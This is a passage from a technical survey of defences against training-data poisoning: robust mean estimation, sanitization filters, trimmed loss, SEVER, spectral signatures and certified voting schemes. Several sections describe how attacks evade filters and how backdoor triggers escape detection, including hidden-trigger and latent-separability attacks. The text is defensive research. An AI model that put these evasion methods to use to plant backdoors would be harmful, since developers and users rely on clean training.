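For Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, the filter's error is, with high probability, at most of order η√log(1/η), regardless of the dimension. This holds even under nasty noise, but η must be below some small constant, and the sample size must be of order d/η², up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 dimensions and η = 5%, d/η² is 4 million. The table compares the methods for such data, leaving out constants.

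| Estimator | Order of error | At d = 10,000 and η = 5% | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean after pruning | η√d | 5 | Fast |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | η√d | 5 | Fast |
| Tukey median | η | 0.05 | Exponential in d |
| Lai and colleagues | η√log d | 0.15 | Polynomial |
| Filter | η√log(1/η) | 0.09 | Polynomial |

If the Gaussian's covariance is unknown, the algorithm has to estimate it first. Subtracting points in pairs gives data with mean zero, whose covariance is the average of the pairwise products of coordinates. A more elaborate filter can estimate that average, but the covariance matrix has d² entries, so the sample has to grow to order d²/η², or about 40 billion points in the example.

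Gradients are rarely Gaussian, so it is better to assume only that the honest points have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. The filter then cannot compare the tails with a Gaussian's. Instead, it scores the most extreme points by their squared distance from the mean and picks a cut-off at random, so that it removes each with a probability proportional to its score. Because the planted points cause the excess variance, they hold at least half of the total score, and on average the filter removes at least as many planted points as honest ones. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in a 2017 paper that the error is at most of order σ√η, given a sample of order (d/η) log d.

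No method can improve on that order of error. With σ = 1, 5% of the honest data might lie 4.5 units out in one direction, which would shift the mean by 0.22 without breaking the bound on the variance. An adversary can delete a real group like this or add a fake one, and neither change can be detected from the data. A robust average may therefore discard a small but genuine group of unusual examples.

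The filter as described uses η to set its thresholds. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that an algorithm can instead try a series of values for η and choose among the resulting estimates with a tournament, though this increases the error by a constant factor. But as with Blanc's learner, a user with no bound on η still can't tell how large the error might be.

The constants hidden in these guarantees matter in practice. When the team implemented the 2016 algorithm as written, it removed no outliers in many realistic cases because its thresholds were too conservative. With tuned thresholds, its error on synthetic data with hundreds of dimensions was almost the same as that from random sampling alone, while the error of every earlier method they tried grew with the dimension. They also tested the algorithm on a well-known genetic dataset whose two main directions of variation reproduce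 a map of Europe. It restored the map after a small number of false samples had destroyed it.

### Faster and simpler versions

By 2019, some estimators ran in nearly linear time, meaning time roughly proportional to the size of the dataset. *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (2025) cites one of them, by Depersin and Lecué.

Many later methods give each point a weight and gradually reduce the weights of suspicious points. They look for weights that minimize the largest variance, with a cap on how much of the data they may discard. This problem isn't convex, because the mean moves whenever the weights change, so a search could get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. Earlier researchers had found that every local minimum gives a good estimate if the cap is below one third, but that above this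 threshold a local minimum can be arbitrarily far from the best solution.

*The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) explains more precisely why simple searches succeed. If the true mean were known, the problem would be convex, so a search could not get stuck in a poor local minimum. The downhill direction that an algorithm can compute from the data is close enough to that of the ideal problem for four simple methods to reach the best possible order of error when the cap is safely below one third. Each method calculates the largest-variance direction only once per step. One of the four is new and needs fewer steps, though each step takes more computation. Halving the part of its error bound that comes from stopping early takes four times as many steps, compared with sixteen times as many for the others.

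The analysis also shows that the required sample size depends on the effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction, so it need not grow with d. If the gradients of a model with a million parameters vary mostly along a few hundred directions, the effective rank is at most a few hundred.

These methods can be used without knowing how heavy the tails of the clean data are, but they still need a bound on η, because the cap has to be slightly above the number of false points. They reach the best order of error only if the covariance is known or the variance is the same in every direction. Otherwise the error bound is again of order σ√η, even for light-tailed data, and there is evidence that no fast algorithm can do much better without far more data.

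### When most of the data are corrupted

All of these methods require a majority of the points to be honest. Suppose only a quarter of the data are honest and form one Gaussian cluster. An adversary can use the rest to build three more clusters of the same size and shape around different centres. No algorithm can then tell which of the four clusters is the honest one, however many points it has.

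It can still return all four centres. This is called list-decodable estimation. Balcan and co-authors introduced the idea in 2008, and *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) applied it to means and other parameters. The algorithm outputs a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. If α = 1 − η is the honest share of the data, about 1/α candidates are enough. Each plausible centre needs at least a fraction α of the points clustered around it, and Gaussian clusters that are far apart can share very few points, so there can't be many more than 1/α such centres.

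Diakonikolas and Kane describe how to find the candidates with a multi-filter, which can split the data as well as remove points. Like the ordinary filter, it looks for a direction with too much variance. If nearly all points fall within a short interval along that direction, the true mean almost certainly does too, and the algorithm discards points far outside the interval. Otherwise it divides the data into two groups that overlap enough for one of them to keep almost all the honest points, wherever the true mean lies. The algorithm repeats this on each group until none has too much variance, and the groups' means become the candidates. To limit the number of groups, it allows a split only if the squared sizes of the new groups add up to no more than the squared size of the old one.

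For Gaussian data with variance 1, the closest candidate on a list of this length can still be off by order √log(1/α), which exceeds 1 when a quarter of the data are honest. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a list of about exp(C log²(1/α)/r²) candidates, for some constant C, can bring the error down to any chosen distance r. They also proved that no method can use a shorter list, apart from the value of C. The length doesn't depend on the dimension, but it grows very fast as r shrinks. If C were 1 and a quarter of the data were honest, an error of 0.5 would take about 2,200 candidates, and an error of 0.1 would take more than 10⁸⁰.

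A list of candidate means can also serve as a starting point for a more accurate estimate. In *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026) study an adversary who can hide any given value with probability at most η but can't invent observations. Such an adversary can't empty any region, so the mean can be estimated to any accuracy with enough data, even if η is above one half. Their algorithm needs a rough first estimate, and they know of no other fast way to get one when most observations may be missing. It therefore computes a list and picks a good candidate by comparing the candidates with one another.

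That comparison works because the adversary can't fabricate a rival cluster. If the adversary could, the algorithm would need outside information to make the choice, such as a few examples known to be honest. A later section covers this approach, called semi-verified learning.

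## Removing or down-weighting suspicious examples

Data sanitization, a common defence against poisoning, removes suspicious examples before training. It scores every example by how unusual it looks and discards the highest-scoring few per cent of each class. The reasoning is that planted examples can't change the model much if they closely resemble honest ones, so an attacker has to make them look different.

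Filters measure how unusual an example is in different ways. Some use its distance from the centre of its class, which for spam is the average of all emails labelled spam. Others measure distance only along the line joining the two class centres, because that direction separates the classes. A filter can also score examples by their distance from their nearest neighbours, by how far they depart from the dataset's main patterns of variation, or by how poorly a model trained on all the data fits them.

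### The most damage an attacker can do past a filter

Testing a filter against known attacks reveals little about untried ones. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* therefore bounds the damage from every attack that a given filter lets through. It uses a loss that is never negative and is at least 1 for a wrong prediction, so a model's average loss is never below its error rate.

Take any model θ. Let L(θ) be its average loss on the clean data and m(θ) its largest loss on any example that would pass the filter. If the attacker adds planted examples equal to a fraction η of the clean data, the combined loss of θ is at most

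L(θ) + η · m(θ).

Training minimizes the combined loss, so the trained model's combined loss can't exceed this value. Its loss on the clean data alone can't exceed it either, because the loss on the planted examples is never negative. Every θ therefore gives a valid bound, and the developer can search for the θ that gives the lowest bound.

Suppose some model has an average clean loss of 0.04, and no example that passes the filter can have a loss above 1 under that model. If the attacker adds 3% more examples, the bound is 0.04 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.07, so the trained model is wrong on at most 7% of the clean data. With a looser filter, passing examples might have losses as high as 6, and the bound for the same model would rise to 22%.

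The search repeatedly finds the example on which the current model does worst, among those that would pass the filter, then adjusts the model to fit that example better. The examples it finds form an actual attack. When the loss is convex and the attacker can't influence the filter, this attack comes close to the bound on large datasets, so the bound does not greatly overstate the damage an attacker can do.

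The bound applies to new data only if the model's loss on fresh clean data is close to its loss on the clean training data, and if the filter doesn't remove honest examples needed for training. Computing the bound also requires the clean data, so a developer can use it to compare filters on trusted datasets, but not to guarantee the performance of a model trained on data of unknown quality.

The researchers first studied an idealised filter that knows the true class centres, using one image dataset of handwritten 1s and 7s and another of dogs and fish. Even when the attacker planted extra data equal to 30% of the clean data, the upper bounds on test error were 7% and 10%, and no attack they ran raised the actual error above 4%.

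Text was much easier to attack. On 25,000 IMDB reviews labelled positive or negative, adding 3% fake reviews raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even with the same idealised filter in place. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of which have nothing to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. Honest reviews differ in thousands of these words, so the filter has to accept a wide range of texts, while the centres of the positive and negative reviews lie close together. A fake review can stay within the accepted range and still contain the combination of words that does the most harm.

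A real filter has to calculate the class centres from the data it receives, so the attacker can also move those centres. With 30% planted data, the attack moved the centres of the handwritten digits far enough to let more extreme examples through, and the test error rose from 1% to 40%. With 5% or less, the bounds still showed that both image datasets were safe.

### Attackers who plan around the filter

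Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five common filters against attacks designed with those filters in mind in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. With 3% planted data, a linear classifier's test error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam email dataset and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews dataset. Older attacks, designed without considering filters, failed against the same five.

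A coordinated attack can evade each type of filter. A filter based on nearest neighbours accepts planted examples that sit close together, because each has near neighbours. A filter based on class centres accepts any example within its threshold. A filter based on loss relies on a model trained on the planted examples, and a successful attack makes that model fit them well, so their loss is low. Penalising large parameters, a standard way to limit the influence of any single example, can make the damage worse, because it leaves the model less able to fit both the planted and the honest examples.

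The attackers in these experiments knew the clean data, the test data and the training method, which real attackers often don't. When the defender used a training method the attackers hadn't planned for, the loss-based filter reduced the damage considerably, but the other filters did not.

An attacker can search the examples that a filter accepts for those that do the most harm. A filter also has to accept honest examples that are hard to classify. For example, a bank's real email warning customers that their accounts are locked and asking them to click a link uses the vocabulary of spam. A planted email with the same words and the label "legitimate" looks just like it, so a filter strict enough to remove the planted email also removes the real one. Anomaly detectors work better against accidental errors, which occur independently and aren't chosen to evade the filter.

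### Retraining without the worst-fitting examples

Trimmed loss uses the model's own loss on each example to identify suspicious ones. The algorithm trains on all the data, then retrains on a fixed share of it, chosen by lowest loss. It then recalculates the loss of every example, including those it dropped, and repeats the process, so an honest example dropped in one round can return in the next.

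Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, found that neural networks fit honest examples sooner than false ones, so the difference in loss is clearest early in training. They tested trimmed loss minimization on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after giving 40% of the images false labels that followed a consistent pattern. Accuracy was 62% with ordinary training, 81% with trimmed loss minimization, and 90% with training on only the correctly labelled images.

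The share of data kept in these tests was 5 percentage points below the true share of correct labels, which a developer would not normally know. A poor guess can reduce accuracy. On a small set of handwritten digits with 30% correct labels, keeping 15% of the data gave 68% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary training on all of it.

The proof for linear regression assumes that the adversary alters only the values to be predicted. If the share of uncorrupted examples is high enough and the algorithm keeps a smaller share than that, each round at least halves the estimate's distance from the true coefficients, until ordinary measurement noise prevents further progress.

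The method is much weaker if the adversary can change the inputs too. A false example with an extreme input can pull the fitted line so close to itself that its loss is small. In *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) tested a trimmed-loss regression algorithm on synthetic data in which 10% of the examples had false inputs and outputs, and its error grew with the number of features.

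### Filtering by gradients

An example's loss measures how badly the model fits it, while its gradient also gives the direction the example pushes the model. Robust averaging of gradients can therefore limit the effect of planted examples that push in a common direction.

Prasad and colleagues use Lai and colleagues' robust method to average the gradients at every step of training. The error in this average has one part that shrinks as the parameters approach their best values and another that stays fixed. If both parts are small and the loss is convex and curves upward in every direction, training ends at a distance from the best parameters that depends on the fixed part. If there is too much corruption, the parameters never move from their starting values.

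On the synthetic regression data, the method's error stayed near 0.1 regardless of the number of dimensions. The team also used it to reconstruct photographs of faces partly covered by random blocks. On these, the method's average error was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for ordinary regression, 0.175 for trimmed loss and 0.05 for the best possible reconstruction.

The method needs a value for η. Developers normally choose such settings using held-out data, but those data are corrupted too, so Prasad and colleagues held a tournament between models trained with different values. On synthetic data, this worked about as well as knowing η.

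The filter for robust averages removes nothing at most training steps, so *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) runs it only after training a model by any standard method. Sever computes each example's gradient at the final parameters, subtracts the average gradient from each, and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. Each example's score is the square of its difference's component along that direction. If the total score is too high, Sever draws a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, removes every example above it and trains again. Otherwise it stops.

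SEVER's guarantee requires that, at every setting of the parameters, the honest gradients have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction and an average within σ√η of the average for the clean source. With probability at least 90%, SEVER then stops at parameters where the gradient on clean data is at most of order σ√η, apart from any inaccuracy in the training method. If the loss is convex, the model's expected loss is also close to the lowest possible. Neither bound grows with the number of parameters.

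This guarantee holds under nasty noise, even if the adversary knows exactly how SEVER works, because any planted examples that remain can't shift the average gradient by much. The five filters that Koh and colleagues defeated have no such link between what they measure and the harm an example can do.

The spam experiment used 4,137 Enron emails described by 5,116 word features. Without planted emails, the test error was 3%. With 1% planted emails, SEVER's error was at most 7.3% under any of the attacks, while the alternatives' highest errors ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. The attacks came from a program that Koh and colleagues wrote to get past other filters. The SEVER team varied the program's settings to find the attack that hurt SEVER most, but didn't design a new attack against it.

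With 3% planted emails, SEVER's error stayed at or below 7% for 42 of 48 attacks but reached 13.5% in the worst case. SEVER had missed some planted emails because the first model classified them correctly, which made their gradients zero. Once SEVER had removed the other planted emails, the retrained model misclassified the ones it had missed, and their scores rose sharply. The researchers had allowed only two rounds of removal, and a third reduced the error to at most 7.4% for the remaining six attacks.

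The drug-design experiment used linear regression to predict protein activity from 410 features. The planted examples pushed the regression towards predicting zero for every input. When they amounted to 10% of the clean data, SEVER's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 without planted data. Most of the other filters did worse than no filter, because they gave the planted examples ordinary scores and so discarded mainly clean data.

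These experiments used a simpler version of SEVER that removes a fixed share of the data for a fixed number of rounds, with that share calculated from the true corrupted fraction. The theory also requires far more data than the experiments used. For linear regression, the proof requires on the order of d⁵/η² examples, where d is the number of features. With 410 features and η at 10%, that is about 10¹⁵ examples, ignoring constant factors, and the training set had 3,084. The good results on real data are therefore experimental findings that the theorem does not guarantee.

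### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Among classifiers, linear ones, which theorists call halfspaces, have the strongest proofs. Several fast algorithms can learn halfspaces under nasty noise if the clean inputs follow a Gaussian or a similar smooth distribution. Under such distributions, few inputs lie very close to any given boundary, and the algorithms rely on this because it means a small mistake in placing the boundary changes few labels.

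This fails when the features are yes-or-no facts, such as whether an email contains a particular word. Suppose a rule calls an email spam if it contains at least two of four listed words. If all 16 combinations are equally common, 6 of them contain exactly two of the words and are therefore at the threshold. Until November 2025, no known algorithm with running time polynomial in both the number of features and 1/ε could robustly learn halfspaces on this kind of data, even if the adversary changed only labels. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) found one in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, and it also works under nasty noise.

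The algorithm first identifies the few features with the most influence on the label. In many halfspaces, the remaining features all have small weights of similar size. The sum of many small independent contributions is close to a bell curve, so the methods for smooth distributions work for those features. Because there are only a few large weights, the algorithm can learn them from a sample so small that it probably contains no corrupted examples. In other halfspaces, the influential features almost entirely determine the label, and a standard method, linear programming, finds a rule that uses them alone. The algorithm tries both approaches and checks which one succeeded.

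The guarantee is numerically weak. The error is at most about η raised to a small constant power, plus ε. When the adversary changes only labels, Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove an exponent of 1/25, which they think could be improved. At η = 1%, the bound is about 83%, which is worse than guessing, and a bound of 10% would require η of around 10⁻²⁵. The proof also assumes that each feature is present in half of the inputs, independently of the others, which is not true of words in emails. The result matters because it shows that discrete data are not a fundamental obstacle to fast robust learning.

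None of these methods is proven to keep test error low for deep networks. The bound in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* requires a convex loss, and without one an attacker could try to steer training into a poor local minimum. Shen and Sanghavi's trimmed-loss analysis covers only a network's last layer, with the others held fixed. SEVER's theorem allows non-convex losses, but for these it guarantees only that training stops at a point where the gradient is close to zero. Diakonikolas and colleagues add that the gradients of clean examples in real data often vary widely in a few directions, which makes σ large and weakens even this guarantee.

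### Spectral signatures and backdoors

A bound on average error would not rule out a backdoor. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) report in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that robust training methods like SEVER could not reliably detect backdoor examples. A likely reason is that the network fits those examples well, so their gradients are small.

They looked instead at the network's internal representation of each image, a list of numbers produced by one of its later layers. The trigger is strong evidence for the false label, so training tends to amplify it, and the planted images end up far from the clean ones in this representation. The detection method, which resembles SEVER, trains the network, takes the representations of all images with a given label, subtracts their average and finds the direction of greatest variance. It then removes the images furthest out along that direction,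 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have planted. After repeating this for every label, it retrains the network from scratch.

The method is guaranteed to be able to separate the planted images from the rest of the class if the averages of the two groups are at least σ√(6/η) apart. Here η is the planted share of the class, and each group has a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. The required distance is about 11σ when η is 5% and more than 24σ when η is 1%, so the guarantee needs a larger gap when the planted share is smaller. Nobody has proved that training will always create such a gap.

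In experiments on CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 images, 250 planted images were often enough to make a network misclassify more than 90% of images with the trigger. The method usually removed all or nearly all of the planted images, though in one case 57 remained. After retraining, the misclassification rate was within about a percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The method failed when applied directly to the pixels. In Shen and Sanghavi's tests, trimmed loss also worked against this attack, cutting the backdoor's success rate from at least 96% to about 1% or less. However, it worked only if each early round of training stopped before the network learned the planted images.

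Other attacks leave a much smaller gap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes one whose planted images carry no visible trigger. In each test, 100 of the 800 images in the attacked class were planted. Spectral signatures marked 135 images for removal, but for most pairs of classes caught none of the planted ones, even though the researchers had specified which class to inspect. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) presents two attacks designed to avoid leaving a gap. On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures caught between 54% and 98% of the planted images in six earlier attacks, but only 13% and 10% in the new ones.

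Researchers still use the spectral signature method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes it for models that process computer code. Backdoors in these models worked every time, even when only 1% of the training examples were poisoned. Tuning can improve detection of known attacks, but it can't guarantee that a new attack will leave the same trace.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every detection method has to assume something about how clean data or attacks look. If a tennis ball appears in a training set only in photographs labelled "dog", an attacker may have planted it as a trigger, or it may be there because dogs often play with tennis balls. The data are the same in both cases, so a detector can't distinguish them without such an assumption. Another kind of defence assumes only a limit on how many examples the attacker controls and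 guarantees predictions against every attack within that limit.

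## Splitting the data and voting to guarantee individual predictions

Partition aggregation provides this kind of guarantee without looking for planted examples. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and lets the models vote, so one planted example can change at most one vote. Levine and Feizi (2020) used the method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* to produce the first robustness certificates for deep networks against attackers who can add, delete or alter any training examples.

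### From votes to a certificate

The developer splits the training data into k parts using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any example into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k. The result depends only on the example, so an attacker who adds or deletes one image can't move any other image to a different part. The developer then trains one model on each part, with a fixed order of examples and a fixed random seed, so the same part always produces the same model. To classify a new input, the developer runs all k models on it and takes the most common answer. Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed list.

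Adding or deleting an example changes one part, and so at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. The winner therefore survives a number of changes equal to half the gap, rounded down. If n_c is the number of votes for the winning class c, the certificate is

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_b + t_b)) / 2⌋,

where the maximum is over all other classes b, and t_b is 1 if b would win a tie against c and 0 if it would lose.

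Suppose a developer splits 50,000 images into 100 parts, and 60 of the 100 models label a new photograph "cat", 30 "dog" and 10 something else. Adding or removing 15 images could turn 15 "cat" votes into "dog" votes, for a tie at 45. If "cat" wins ties, the answer is guaranteed against 15 such changes, or 0.03% of the training set. If "dog" wins ties, it is guaranteed against only 14. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered image may land in a different part. The guarantee therefore covers only seven altered images under either tie rule.

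### Stable answers and correct answers

The certificate does not assume that the training data are clean, as Ghitu and Wicker point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which extends the method to text. Suppose an attacker made 10 changes before the developer received the data. The clean data then differ from the received data by 10 changes, so if the vote is certified against up to 15 changes, models trained on the clean data would have produced the same answer.

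That answer can still be wrong, because a mistaken answer can win by a wide margin and so have a large certificate. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote labels correctly and whose certificates cover a given number of changes. For new images, the vote guarantees only a stable answer, while Balcan and colleagues' robustly reliable learner can guarantee a correct one if its assumptions hold.

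Certified accuracy also assumes that the attacker can choose the worst attack for each test image separately. Suppose a test set has two images, both classified correctly, and one planted example could change the answer on either but not on both. Certified accuracy would be 0%, even though no such attack could push actual accuracy below 50%. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, found a small difference for a single change on CIFAR-10. With 50 parts, certified accuracy was 67.9%, while the guaranteed accuracy over the whole test set was 68.8%.

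### The accuracy lost by splitting

Each model trains on only 1/k of the data, so splitting the data into more parts makes each model less accurate. Voting recovers some of that accuracy because the models make different mistakes. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column is the largest number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is still 50%.

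| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

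Digits are so easy to recognise that a model trained on only 50 of them is right 77% of the time. On CIFAR-10, which is much harder, going from 50 parts to 250 raises the largest possible certificate from 25 changes to 125, since no certificate can exceed half the number of parts. But the vote becomes so much less accurate that the number of changes at which certified accuracy is still 50% falls from 9 to 5.

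Splitting the data reduces accuracy more when there are many classes. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used 1.28 million reduced-size images from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A single model trained on all of them was right 52.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.9% when the data was split into three parts and to 18.3% when it was split into 16. A vote among 16 models cannot withstand more than eight changes to the training data, or 0.0006% of this dataset.

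Wang and Feizi estimate how many parts a dataset can be split into by dividing its size by the number of examples one model needs to reach the desired accuracy. If a model needs 100,000 images, a million images can be split into about ten parts. The estimate is slightly low, because the vote is usually more accurate than a single model, but a developer can make it with little compute by training one model on a small share of the data.

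Splitting can also help against attacks too large for the certificate to cover, because one planted example rarely controls a model's vote in practice. Wang and Feizi tested a backdoor whose trigger was a black square. With 32 planted images, the backdoor worked on 70% of test images against a single model but only 23% against a vote among 16 models, each trained on about two of the planted images. With 384 planted images, it worked on more than 97% in both cases.

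If the attacker can change only labels, splitting reduces accuracy far less, because all the models can share the trustworthy images and only the labels need splitting. Levine and Feizi first train a network on the unlabelled images to extract features, then train a simple classifier for each part on its own labels. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, the vote's accuracy is 89.0%, and certified accuracy stays at or above 50% for up to 392 label flips, or 0.8% of the labels. Each flip counts as one change because the method assigns images to parts without using their labels.

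Graph neural networks, which classify items partly by the links between them, also lose accuracy when each model has few labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) restores accuracy to between 70% and 80% in most cases. It uses co-training and self-training, which treat confident predictions on unlabelled items as extra labels.

### Larger certificates from the same data

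Finite aggregation, which Wang and colleagues introduced, uses each example in several models. A developer might cut the data into 1,600 pieces instead of 100 and train 1,600 models, each on 16 pieces. Every model still trains on 1% of the data, and every piece goes to 16 models. If the vote shares match those in the earlier example, "cat" beats "dog" by 960 to 480.

One planted example can now affect 16 votes. If all 16 moved from "cat" to "dog", the gap of 480 would shrink by 32, and the certificate would again be 15. But the models that share a piece rarely all agree. If 12 of them had voted "cat", two "dog" and two something else, the gap could shrink by at most 2 × 12 + 2 = 26. If no piece could shrink the gap by more than 26, the certificate would rise to 18.

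*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the votes for losing classes. Suppose 45 models answer "cat", 35 "dog", 10 "deer" and 10 "frog". The gap between the top two is 10, so the ordinary certificate is 5 if "cat" wins ties. In a run-off, all 100 models choose between the top two classes by the scores they give each. If 15 of the 20 models that answered "deer" or "frog" score "cat" above "dog", "cat" wins 60 to 40, and overturning that result directly takes more than 10 changed votes.

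An attacker could also interfere with the first round, either by pushing "cat" out of the top two or by replacing "dog" with a class that does better in the run-off. The certificate is therefore based on whichever attack needs the fewest changes. In the example, both first-round attacks need at least 13 changes, so the certificate is 10.

The next table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the training data is split into 50 parts. The last method trains 16 models on each part with different random seeds and averages their scores before the vote.

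| Method | Models trained | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition aggregation | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| Finite aggregation | 800 | 60.6% | 48.9% | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| Finite aggregation with run-off | 800 | 61.7% | 51.2% | 37.1% | 22.1% |
| Averaged models with run-off | 800 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |

Finite aggregation leaves accuracy on clean data at about 70%, and the run-off lowers it slightly. With 32 averaged models per part, Rezaei and colleagues report 47.6% at 20 changes. That jump is surprisingly large, since going from 16 to 32 models hardly changed the results on traffic signs.

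Even a cheap attack would remove much of this protection. Carlini and colleagues put the cost of poisoning 0.01% of an image collection at $60. In CIFAR-10, that share would be five images. Altering them counts as ten changes, at which the methods in the table guarantee correct answers on only 46% to 53% of test images.

### Using each model's own robustness

All these certificates rely on the assumption that one planted example can change any vote of a model trained on it, which is far too pessimistic for a model trained on 5,000 labels. In April 2026, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues replaced this assumption in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*. Their method, EnsembleCert, calculates how many label flips would move each model's vote to each other class. It then searches for the combination of vote changes that alters the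 outcome with the fewest flips in total.

Suppose ten models vote seven to three for "cat", and "cat" wins ties. An attacker has to switch three votes, so the ordinary certificate is 2. If each of the seven models needs at least 100 flips to switch, the attacker needs at least 300, and the certificate rises to 299.

The hard part is counting the flips for one neural network. Mohgaonkar and colleagues rely on a result showing that training a very wide network is equivalent to a simpler method based on similarities between examples. With strong enough regularization (a penalty that limits how closely the model fits the data), the score for a new input is a sum over the training examples. Each example adds its similarity to the input if its label is positive and subtracts it if its label is negative.

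If five training examples contribute +4, +3, +3, +2 and −2, the score is +10 and the prediction is positive. Flipping the first label turns +4 into −4 and lowers the score to +2. Flipping one of the labels worth +3 then lowers it to −4. An attacker does best by flipping the largest contributions first, so two flips are the minimum needed to change this prediction.

On CIFAR-10, a vote among 10 models was certified against a median of 219 label flips, compared with 173 for a vote among 1,000 models of the same type. These medians cover only the images that the vote labelled correctly. On MNIST, the medians were 356 flips with 12 models and 82 with 1,200. EnsembleCert is still not the strongest defence on CIFAR-10, where Levine and Feizi's vote among 1,000 models had reached 392 flips with a different type of classifier.

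Splitting can waste robustness that a model already has, which may be the more important finding. A single model trained on all the CIFAR-10 labels still had some of its predictions certified against 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas an ordinary vote among 1,000 models can't certify any prediction against more than 500. On the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, a single model's certified accuracy was still close to 80% at the number of flips where the best vote's had fallen to zero.

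The method covers only label flips, so it doesn't protect against planted images. Its counts of how many flips each model withstands are exact only for infinitely wide networks. The outputs of a network of width w can differ from those of an infinitely wide one by an amount of order ln(w)/√w, which shrinks slowly as w grows. EnsembleCert can also handle networks of ordinary width, but only with looser estimates of these counts.

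### Randomizing the training data

Another way to limit an attacker's influence is randomized smoothing, which adds randomness to the data before training, repeats this many times and takes the most common prediction. In 2020, Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed a version that flips each training label with a fixed probability. For linear classifiers, they could calculate the average outcome exactly, without training many models.

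Bagging, another version, trains each model on a small random sample of the data. If a fraction η of the data is corrupted, a sample of b examples contains no corrupted examples with probability (1 − η)^b. For η = 0.1% and b = 100, that is 90.5%, so an attacker can affect at most 9.5% of the models. If 60% of models would answer "cat" and 30% "dog", "cat" still wins by 50.5% to 39.5% in the worst case.

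The percentages in this calculation are averages over all possible samples, and the developer has to estimate them from a limited number of models. Each certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, often set at 0.1%, and these errors add up over many predictions. Certificates from partition aggregation don't have this chance of error. Partition aggregation also did better on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues compared published results for 10 changes and found certified accuracy above 46% for partition aggregation and below 40% for random sampling.

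Bagging assumes that a planted example controls any model that trains on it, however small the change. Adding noise to the images can limit the effect of small changes, but the mathematics becomes difficult when a defence combines several kinds of randomness. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, October 2026) solved this problem. An f-divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the clean and corrupted data have similar distributions after randomization, the attack can't change the vote much.

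Their method groups the random samples by the number s of corrupted examples they contain, bounds the divergence within each group and takes a weighted average. Suppose the attacker can move each image by a distance of at most Δ, and the defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For one common divergence, the bound on the share of votes that can change is

Σ Pr[s] · (2Φ(Δ√s / 2σ) − 1),

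where Pr[s] is the probability of drawing s corrupted examples and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If Δ equals σ, a single corrupted example affects at most 38% of the votes in its group, instead of 100%. In the bagging example, the attacker's total influence falls from 9.5% to 3.7%. The noise also makes the models less accurate, so the larger margin comes at a price.

For backdoors, the framework also adds noise to the test image and includes the size of the trigger in the distance. The trigger adds to this distance even when a sample contains no corrupted examples, which makes backdoors harder to certify.

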